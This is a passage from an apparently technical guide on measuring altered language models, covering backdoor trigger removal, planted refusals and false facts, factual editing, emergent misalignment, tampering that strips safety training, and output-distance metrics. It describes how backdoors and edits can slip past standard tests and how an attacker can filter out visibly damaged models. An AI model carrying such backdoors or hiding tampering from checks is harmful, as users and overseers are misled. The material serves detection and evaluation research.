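The other method subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's intermediate values. Measured by exact matching, it was 95% effective on Llama and 75% effective on Qwen. The researcher then had another language model sort the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused, and compared the share of good replies with the share expected without a trigger. On Llama, 30.47% of replies were good after the removal and 65.63% were expected to be, so the method restored about 46% of the good replies. On Qwen, it restored about 28%.

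The 46% counts wrong and strange replies as failures too, so a method that removed the backdoor completely but damaged the model would also score badly. It also comes from a different setting of the method than the 95%, so it is not simply a corrected version of that figure. A tester who relied on exact matching would have chosen a setting where Llama gave only about a tenth as many good replies as at the best setting, and where nearly 70% of its replies were a slightly shortened form of the planted refusal.

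This analysis covers two models of similar size, one trigger and one planted sentence, so it can't show how often exact matching fails this badly. The problem doesn't arise when the planted behaviour can take only one form, such as a class label. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found the same weakness in other models. They trained student models to imitate teacher models that refused any request containing a trigger. One student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts and about 4% of the same prompts without the trigger. Exact matching gave every student a score of 0.0%, because the students' refusals were worded differently. Some refusals gave the trigger as the reason, describing it as a typing error in the request.

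Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to judge which replies counted as refusals. For the teacher models, which repeated the planted sentence almost word for word, the judge's figures were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. In a small sample, the judge also agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 replies.

Judges make mistakes, though, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these distort a measured rate. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. On average, then,

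measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. The example concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules, but the formula applies to any rate that a judge measures. The same kind of error could distort the comparison between an altered model and its original if the two write in different styles.

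The number of attempts also matters when a model samples its words at random. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 392 attempts. Testers can compare two rates fairly only if they allow the same number of attempts for both.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A high attack success rate doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a model. In a 2024 security conference paper, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for triggers in 54 ordinary models from trusted sources. They found 315 that worked, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one standard image classifier give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made a text classifier misjudge 90% of them. Each of the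 14 text models had a trigger of ten words or fewer that worked more than 80% of the time.

For triggers meant to work on every class, Tao and colleagues calculated the success rate over the whole test set, including images that already belonged to the target class. This makes almost no difference when there are 1,000 classes, as there were for the 93.82% result. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a trigger that did nothing could score about 10%. The usual definition leaves out images from the target class. Under that definition, their average of 88.31% for patches on CIFAR-10 models would be about 87%, if the models still recognized those images.

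Tao and colleagues trace these natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers found using three CIFAR-10 models mostly worked more than 70% of the time on other models trained on the same data, though one worked on only about half the images for some models. If an unrelated clean model responds to a suspicious trigger, the cause may well be natural. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of tampering, because natural backdoors differ somewhat between models. The best comparison is with the reference model the suspect copy came from. If the reference model responds to the trigger just as often, the alteration did not introduce the behaviour.

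Even in a model with a planted backdoor, an input that produces the behaviour at a high rate may not be the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tested thousands of random vocabulary items on a backdoored safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, and 97% of them changed its verdict on harmful prompts from "unsafe" to "safe". They conclude that a high rate shows that a behaviour can be brought out, but does not prove that someone planted a trigger for it.

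### The need for a known trigger

The main limit of the attack success rate is that measuring it requires the trigger, which a user who merely suspects a backdoor does not have. Someone who suspected the edited spam filter might add "tulip" to the 400 spam emails and find that 5% got through, the same as for the original. They would learn only that "tulip" is not the trigger.

Inputs that only resemble a backdoor's trigger sometimes activate it. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. But when Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors with strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

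A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy and, if they can guess the target answer, the false positive rate. But neither figure changed when Astra planted its backdoor in the digit classifier.

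## Measuring damage beyond the intended target

The attack success rate measures an alteration's effect on the inputs an attacker chose. The false positive rate measures one side effect, how often the planted answer appears on ordinary inputs, but an alteration can have many others. The weights that store one fact or behaviour also affect others, so a narrow change can have wider effects. A language model can answer questions on any subject, so a tester has to choose which of its other behaviours to check. Researchers who edit facts in language models faced this problem early, because an edit is useful only if it leaves everything else unchanged.

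### Three measures from factual editing

Factual editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, for instance after a country elects a new president. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented an editing method called ROME and CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 test cases built around false statements. One such statement might be that the Louvre is in Rome.

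Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, tested with the wording of the edit itself. For an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, that wording could be "The Louvre is in the city of". The rephrasing score is the same share for other wordings, such as "To see the Louvre, travel to". The neighbourhood score measures specificity, which means leaving related but distinct facts unchanged. The test uses subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as Notre-Dame, and the score is how often the model still gives Paris a higher probability than Rome.

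In an invented example, a tester makes 100 edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and checks each edit with two rephrasings and ten neighbouring facts.

| Test | Prompts | Passed before editing | Passed after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new answer, same wording | 100 | 3 | 98 |
| Prefers the new answer, rephrased | 200 | 8 | 150 |
| Prefers the old answer, neighbouring fact | 1,000 | 800 | 720 |

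Edit success is 98%, the rephrasing score is 75% and the neighbourhood score is 72%. The original model already failed on 20% of the neighbouring facts, so the net loss after editing is 8 points, not 28. In a test of 1,000 questions, that loss could combine 100 new errors with 20 accidental corrections, which would show up only if the two models' answers were compared question by question.

Meng and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which here is 3/(1/0.98 + 1/0.75 + 1/0.72), or about 80%. If the neighbourhood score were 10%, the harmonic mean would fall to 24%, while the ordinary average would still be 61%. An editing method that does well on two tests but fails the third therefore gets a low combined score.

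Their results for GPT-J, the model that the PoisonGPT post later edited, show why all three tests are necessary. The figures are percentages.

| Editing method | Edit success | Rephrasing | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, a separate network that predicts the weight changes | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
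| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning scored very well on the first two tests, but it also spread the new answer to nearly nine in ten neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbouring facts, but the edits then often failed when the wording changed. The same spillover appeared in text generated by a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. When the physicist Pierre Curie's field was changed to medicine, two of the methods also caused the model to describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist.

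The measured damage depends on which neighbouring facts are tested. An older test set, zsRE, checks specificity with an unrelated fact picked at random. GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of these right before editing and 23.2% after plain fine-tuning, which suggests almost no harm. On CounterFact's neighbouring facts, the model's score fell from 78.1% to 40.4% with the same method. Meng and colleagues conclude that random facts are a poor gauge of damage, because an edit is most likely to spill over onto related subjects.

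### Whether the standard tests overstate success

By 2025, scores near 100% for edit success were common, but two groups of researchers argued that these scores overstated how well editing worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7B-Chat's wrong answers, one at a time. They then tested the edited models the way an ordinary question-answering benchmark would. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual editing tests.

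Two features of the editing tests explain most of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test program gives the model the correct answer so far and has it predict only the next token, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The second is that the program cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut, one edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. On Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate was 95.4% with the cut and 47.8% when the reply continued until the model ended it.

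The 38.5% average also needs careful reading because it includes a method that scored 1.2%, while the best two reached 61.1% and 58.5%. A right answer followed by nonsense is a failure for someone correcting a model's knowledge, but someone planting a false claim may be satisfied if the reply begins with it. The stricter test could therefore understate how well a hostile edit works.

A second criticism is that an edited model may not have learned the new fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked them to complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models tended to answer "English" again. After editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts from CounterFact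 and 69.4% of negated ones. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, which may explain part of this result. The failure was much less common on another test set, where the two rates were 77.5% and 6.2%.

Liu and colleagues then asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the CounterFact sentences with the new answer, but it answered the true-or-false question correctly for only 37.3% of the same statements. Anyone checking for a planted fact should therefore ask about it in several forms, because a model may label a false statement false and still write it when completing a sentence.

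The neighbourhood score compares only two answers, so a model that now places Notre-Dame in London still passes if it rates Paris as more likely than Rome. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) presents a stricter version that puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring question. For example, the statement that the Louvre is in Rome comes just before the question of where Notre-Dame is.

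Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, compared edited models directly with their originals. After MEMIT made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the neighbourhood score had slipped only from 89.3% to 87.7%. But on 23.2% of the questions that the edits should have left alone, a different token now ranked first. The standard score can also put methods in the wrong order. A method called WISE had a neighbourhood score of 83.4%, worse than MEMIT's, although the top token stayed the same on 97.7% of questions. (WISE had also made only 18% of its edits succeed.)

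A model's first token can change without the answer becoming wrong, since the model might switch from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT". Agreement with the original therefore measures any kind of change, not just the particular kind of error that the neighbourhood score measures.

### General ability after one edit and after many

Even thorough tests of neighbouring facts reveal little about whether a model can still write fluent text or solve problems, so testers also measure perplexity and run general benchmarks. The results vary enormously after a single edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes two edits made with the ROME method. One placed Sri Lanka south of Australia and left perplexity almost unchanged, while the other moved China to Antarctica and multiplied perplexity by 50. The second is a known type of failure in which the subject is a single token at the start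 of the sentence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's mean perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, with extreme cases in the tens of millions.

Damage usually grows as edits accumulate. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two editing methods brought Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three language tasks close to zero after 100 edits. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about half, and accuracy near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), repeated edits with most methods left code-generating models unable to solve any test problem. Many of the models produced no program that compiled. One produced programs that all compiled but all failed when run, so a tester who checked only compilation would have missed the damage.

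Edited models don't always collapse this way. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports a method that kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a method that trains on stories containing the new facts. Researchers who introduce a method have a reason to show rival methods failing, and their results for the same rival can conflict. AlphaEdit, which is meant to confine its changes to directions that don't affect other knowledge, stayed fairly stable over 3,000 edits to LLaMA3 in *MetaKE* (2026), but dropped sharply at some point within 10,000 edits in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026). The *MetaKE* experiment applied edits in batches of 100, so the number of edits was not the only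 difference between the two.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) compared only existing methods. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and method had fallen to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. One of them, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 62.75% to 27.50%. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 100% and the neighbourhood score looked normal. Both tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and a model can apparently pass them after losing most of its other abilities.

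Anand also found damage that didn't show up in MMLU scores. A cautious form of fine-tuning left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75% after 1,000 edits. Anand then asked the model about facts that nobody had edited and supplied documents with each question, some correct, some out of date and some deliberately misleading. The model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Every question came with misleading documents, so the drop in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

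To test whether this was just general degradation, Anand added random noise to the original model's weights at five strengths. Noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37.25% harmed the model's judgement of documents less than the careful edits did. The edits had evidently damaged a particular skill, though they also worsened perplexity, a general measure, from 9.80 to 28.96.

### Emergent misalignment

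Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and a follow-up, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarizes their experiment. They fine-tuned language models on replies containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise disturbing answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. The second control suggests that the effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its flaws.

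Later studies mostly use the same scoring method, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. A second language model reads each free-form answer and rates it from 0 to 100 on alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Without the coherence rule, a model that produces gibberish after fine-tuning could be mistaken for a malicious one.

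A low rate of misaligned answers is hard to interpret without comparing it to the rate from a model fine-tuned on harmless data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, fine-tuned a model on aesthetic preferences and asked it Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) were misaligned. The paper cites a rate of 4.01% from other researchers who used deliberately misaligned code. The two figures come from separate experiments, so it means little that the first is higher, but a rate of about 5% does not prove that the training data were malicious. The misaligned answers might come from a general weakening of safety training or from a loss of ability, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

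The misalignment rate also depends on which answers the denominator includes. The study design specified 1,200 answers per model. If the 918 coherent answers came from one model, nearly a quarter of its answers failed the coherence test, and only 4.5% of all its answers were misaligned.

Models also differ in how far the effect spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and scored eight kinds of behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate hardly changed, from 13.5% before fine-tuning to 13.7% afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that the effect also varies across questions within a single model. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the original model's internal values, before any narrow fine-tuning. The misalignment rate a study reports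 therefore depends on the questions used.

Researchers use general capability scores to check whether a measured rise in misalignment is real, and whether ordinary benchmarks would have revealed the change in the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* flags models whose large rise in misalignment came with a large loss of capability, because the judge can give a weaker model worse marks even if its disposition hasn't changed. Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss a change. In *Bioalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model to look more favourably on biological systems. Neither model's score moved by more than 2.4 points on any of five standard benchmarks, and six of the ten changes were improvements. The new attitude was the intended result, so the experiment isn't evidence about side effects.

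### Scoring safety and capability together

If someone tampers with a model to make it comply with harmful requests, a safety test alone can be misleading. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models under nine kinds of tampering. Its safety score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model complies with a harmful request in a specific and convincing way. It measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The main comparison included only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original capability score.

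Without this limit on capability loss, a search for the highest harm score turned up an altered version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%. It was among the most dangerous models by safety score alone, but it may have been too damaged to give anyone useful help.

The opposite mistake is to credit a defence with safety that comes from the model losing ability. One method for making models resist tampering lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst harm score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

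Within the 10% limit, each of the 21 models had at least one altered version with a harm score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harm scores with little loss of capability, so a higher score does not show that anyone meant to remove a safeguard. Most of the defences failed against full-strength tampering. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can only increase the work required.

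Even a combined score can hide the reason for a difference. After tampering, versions of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions usually had higher harm scores than the base versions. Hossain and colleagues found that the instruction-trained models wrote better replies to harmful requests but refused about as often as the base models, so counting refusals alone would not have shown the difference.

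The capability limit is also fairly loose. A model that scores 45% can lose 4.5 points and stay within the limit, and the standard error on 560 questions is about 2 points. The limit can exclude badly damaged models, but it can't show that an altered model is as capable as before. One benchmark also doesn't represent every skill. When MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

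### Whether side effects give tampering away

General tests would catch some tampering, since alterations so often cause wider damage. A model reduced to guessing on MMLU would fail any serious check, and perplexity would have exposed the careful edits that left the MMLU score in Anand's study unchanged. But these cases mostly involve hundreds of edits or broad retraining, and an attacker may need to change much less.

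Model owners face a similar problem when they plant fingerprints, which have a legitimate purpose. A fingerprint is a secret prompt with a planted reply, which lets an owner recognize a copy of their model even when another company is running it. It works much like a backdoor, and it too must leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, planted fingerprints in three language models and measured accuracy on four sets of questions. Averaged over the models, the editing methods lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points, less than the standard error of a 10,000-question test. Perplexity rose by at most 0.56.

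A method can also do little harm because it usually fails to make the intended change. With one older editing method, Mistral-7B gave the planted reply only 16% of the time. But with both versions of Li and colleagues' method, all three models gave it every time, and the models edited with one version averaged 71.15% on the questions, compared with 71.06% for the originals. These averages could hide a larger loss in a single model. Fine-tuning the fingerprints in with a common method did visible damage, so the result for precise edits does not extend to every way of planting a reply.

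An attacker can run the same tests as a checker. Hossain and colleagues set aside altered models that had lost too much capability, and anyone who wants an alteration to go unnoticed has a reason to do the same. The tampered models that reach users may therefore show less damage than those typically produced in a laboratory.

Some side effects appeared only on prompts similar to the planted ones, so the question sets could not detect them. When Li and colleagues used ordinary English phrases as triggers, models edited with older methods gave the planted reply about 60% to 68% of the time if a longer prompt merely ended with the phrase. This never happened in their tests of the triggers and editing method they designed themselves.

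## Measuring how far an altered model has moved from the original

The benchmarks in the previous section score each model separately, and a tester looks for damage by comparing the scores. A tester who has the reference model can also give both models the same inputs and measure how much their outputs differ. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls accuracy and perplexity "capability metrics" because they describe how well a single model performs. It calls measures of how far one model's behaviour is from another's "distance metrics". An altered model can be as capable as the original and still give quite different answers.

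### Answer flips

An answer flip is a test question whose score changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two models. If L answers go from right to wrong and G go from wrong to right on a test of N questions, then

answer flip rate = (L + G)/N

change in accuracy = (G − L)/N

Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After an alteration, it gets 80 of those 700 wrong and 80 of the other 300 right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 160 answers, or 16%, have flipped.

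Dutta and colleagues introduced this measure for compressed language models. They took chat versions of the Llama 2 and Yi models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, quantized them in up to six ways, and tested them on seven sets of questions. They reported that accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percentage points while up to 13.6% of answers flipped, although accuracy dropped by 2.36 points in the case with the most flips. Many answers flipped even when accuracy did not change. The table shows some of their results in per cent, including one from a separate test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

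| Model and test | Quantization | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 8-bit | 47.21 | −2.36 | 13.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical common sense | 4-bit | 77.20 | 0.00 | 6.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 4-bit | 63.17 | −0.78 | 5.65 |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 8-bit, weights only | 63.17 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Cohere's Command R+, GSM8K | 8-bit | 69.52 | 0.00 | 12.43 |

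The GSM8K result amounts to 164 flips among 1,319 problems, 82 in each direction. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) later tested several models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2 and found that behaviour usually changed even when accuracy and perplexity held steady.

The flip rate leaves out cases where a model swaps one wrong answer for another. Dutta and colleagues reasoned that users may care less about these changes, and that two models rarely give identical wrong answers on free-form tests. Counting wrong-to-wrong changes would raise the 13.6% figure to 20.9%.

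To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Llama 2 70B's average score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the quantization method. The 13B model's score rose with some methods, from 6.52 to as high as 6.86, which they attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed, since the change may not make a model worse at a particular job. Some answers can also flip between two runs of an unaltered model, so a tester has to know how many flips are normal before treating them as a warning.

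### Why opposite flips nearly cancel

On MMLU, a test with four-option questions, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed about 81 answers per 1,000, but its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. It lost about 32 right answers and gained about 24, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. If the 81 changes had been random, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. About 51 right answers would have become wrong. The other 30 changes would have been to wrong answers, and only about 10 of those would have become right, because only one of the three other options is correct.

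Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its best and second-best answers. Quantization introduces small errors into these probabilities, which can swap the top two answers only if they were already close. Models tend to have wider margins when they are right. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. The 4-bit version therefore changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected if the three remaining options were equally likely.

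*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. It concerns reward models, which score replies so that a training program can tell which of two is better. If m is the original model's margin between the two replies, and the errors from quantization follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals σ, and 2.3% when it is twice σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

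All of this applies to errors with no particular direction. Tampering with a model to make it recommend a certain drug pushes its answers one way, so there is no reason to expect gains to offset losses. Accuracy can still stay nearly the same, but only because the change affects few of the test questions.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity is based on an average of log probabilities, so increases for some tokens can offset decreases for others. Dutta and colleagues illustrated this by adding random noise to the log probabilities from Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level they tried, but the share of tokens the model ranked first in a sample of Wikipedia text fell from 61.3% without noise to 21.5% with the strongest noise. The illustration is somewhat artificial because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them to do so would have raised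 perplexity.

Perplexity also depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next in the sample text. Suppose that token is "the", and both models give it a probability of 0.3. The original gives "a" 0.5 and "his" 0.2, while the altered model gives "a" 0.2 and "his" 0.5. When generating text, the original would most often choose "a" here and the altered model "his", but this position contributes equally to both perplexities.

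*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proves that two models can have almost exactly the same perplexity and still rank a different token first at every position in a text. The proof shows that such cases are possible, not that compression often produces them. The paper also proposes counting the positions where a compressed model's output would have to be corrected to reproduce the original model's text. Even one changed token can alter the rest of a reply.

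### Token flips, total variation and KL divergence

To compare two language models token by token, a tester uses teacher forcing, so that both models predict each token of a text from the same preceding words. Let p(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v at one position, and q(v) the probability that the altered model gives it. A token flip occurs if the token with the highest p is not the token with the highest q. The other two measures use all the probabilities:

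total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Testers usually average the results over all positions in a text. The token flip rate is the share of positions with a flip.

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one model's prediction into the other's, so it always lies between 0 and 1. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to explain its results. KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural and the bit if it has base 2.

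The table compares two changes to a prediction with only two possible tokens.

| Original probabilities | Altered probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.051 | No |

For the close contest, KL divergence is 0.55 × log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × log(0.45/0.55), or about 0.020. For the one-sided contest, it is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.15), or about 0.051. A tenth of the probability moves in both cases, but KL divergence is two and a half times as large in the one-sided contest, even though the top token stays the same. This is because KL divergence depends on the ratios between the old and new probabilities, and the less likely token's probability has tripled in the one-sided contest.

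Unlikely tokens can dominate KL divergence for the same reason. If one token's probability falls from 1% to one in a million and the other tokens gain the difference in proportion to their own probabilities, total variation is 0.01, but KL divergence is about 0.08. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the one-sided contest changes it from 0.051 to 0.070, while total variation remains 0.10.

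Qamar and colleagues found that two altered models with similar accuracy and flip rates could have very different total variation. They made two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, where the original scored 32.1%. One version scored 32.1%, flipped 2.94% of answers and had a total variation of 0.221. The other scored 32.2%, flipped 2.48% and had a total variation of 0.055. The total variation values are much higher than the flip rates partly because they cover the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt, whereas the answers depended only on the options listed. Much of the probability that moved may have belonged to tokens that didn't affect the answer.

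A model's answers can also stay the same while the probabilities behind them change. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two small models in the same study chose "true" every time, before quantization and at every level of it, so their accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions for which "true" was correct. In such a case, a tester can see the change only by comparing the original model's probabilities with the quantized model's.

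### From total variation to changed tokens

People who read a model's reply see only its tokens, so it helps to know how many tokens a given distance changes. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. The token flip rate, which is the share of top tokens that changed, had a median ratio to total variation of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore usually meant that about 2% of the top tokens changed.

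A simple case suggests why the ratio is close to one. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position, that the leading token's probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across positions, and that an alteration raises or lowers it by 0.02 at random. Total variation is then 0.02. Only the 4% of positions where the leading token had a probability below 0.52 can flip, and the alteration lowers that probability in half of them, so 2% flip, which matches the total variation. In real text, Almeida Felicio found that positions where the top two tokens had similar probabilities were relatively common, which adds flips, but that the probabilities of other tokens also changed, which adds total variation without adding flips. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

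The ratio is not guaranteed to be near one. Almeida Felicio proves only that a token flip requires a total variation at that position of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, a total variation of 0.002 can flip the token. The altered copies typically produced 16% of the flips that the proven limit allows. The ratio stays near one for alterations that, like random noise, affect positions whether the top two probabilities are close or far apart.

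Flips, however, grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A small alteration moves probabilities in proportion to its size, but KL divergence grows with the square of its size. In the close contest above, lowering the leading token's probability from 0.55 to 0.54 gives a KL divergence of 0.0002. Lowering it ten times as far, to 0.45, gives 0.020, a hundred times as much. Cutting KL divergence to a quarter should therefore only halve the number of flips.

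Almeida Felicio found this pattern in versions of Google's Gemma 3 that Google had trained to withstand quantization. Their KL divergence was 29% to 57% of that of ordinary quantized versions, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% of the ordinary versions' rate. The square-root relation holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit models. Above that, the flip rate increases faster than the square root of the divergence.

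### KL divergence on different texts

The number of flips that a given KL divergence implies also depends on the text. Almeida Felicio attributes this mostly to averaging KL divergence over all tokens before taking the square root.

Suppose that every token in one 100-token text has a KL divergence of 0.01. In a second text of the same length, four tokens have a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01. But the number of flips depends on the square root of each token's divergence, which averages 0.10 in the first text and 0.02 in the second, so the first should have about five times as many flips. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the divergence is spread more evenly.

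The number of flips per unit of square-root KL divergence varied about fourfold across the models and texts in the study. To see how often this would mislead a reader, Almeida Felicio paired altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with more flips also had the greater distance. KL divergence put 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order when both copies came from the same model and text. It misordered 10.8% of pairs from different models and texts, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

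Almeida Felicio then wrote down predictions before testing eight of the 19 models on a new kind of text, Python code. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. The square-root relation also held, but three more detailed predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. The prediction that every kind of alteration would follow the same curve to within 5.5% failed for all eight, though it was so strict that most of the original results would have failed it too.

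In a further test with three new models, total variation also did worse on code. The median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the predicted minimum of 0.99. For Mistral-Nemo, a tester who assumed a ratio of one would have overestimated the number of changed tokens by about 10%.

Figures from separate studies can differ even more. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 popular models on passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The median KL divergence was 0.44 bits per byte after 8-bit quantization and 0.49 after 4-bit quantization. Almeida Felicio's medians for one common rounding method rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0009 nats per token at 8 bits to 0.108 at 4 bits.

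Going from 8 bits to 4 made very little difference in one study and a large difference in the other. Different units can't explain this, but the studies also used different texts, models and quantization methods. Kishino and colleagues also estimated KL divergence indirectly, from the log probability that each model assigned to whole passages. Other researchers count only the tokens in a model's reply, or only the 20 to 60 most likely tokens at each position. A reported KL divergence therefore means little without knowing the text, unit and method used.

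### Distance and harm

Even a careful measurement of distance doesn't show whether the changes made the model worse. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence from the original on mathematics problems (0.10 nats) and nearly the same token flip rate. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy, and the other had gained 4.8.

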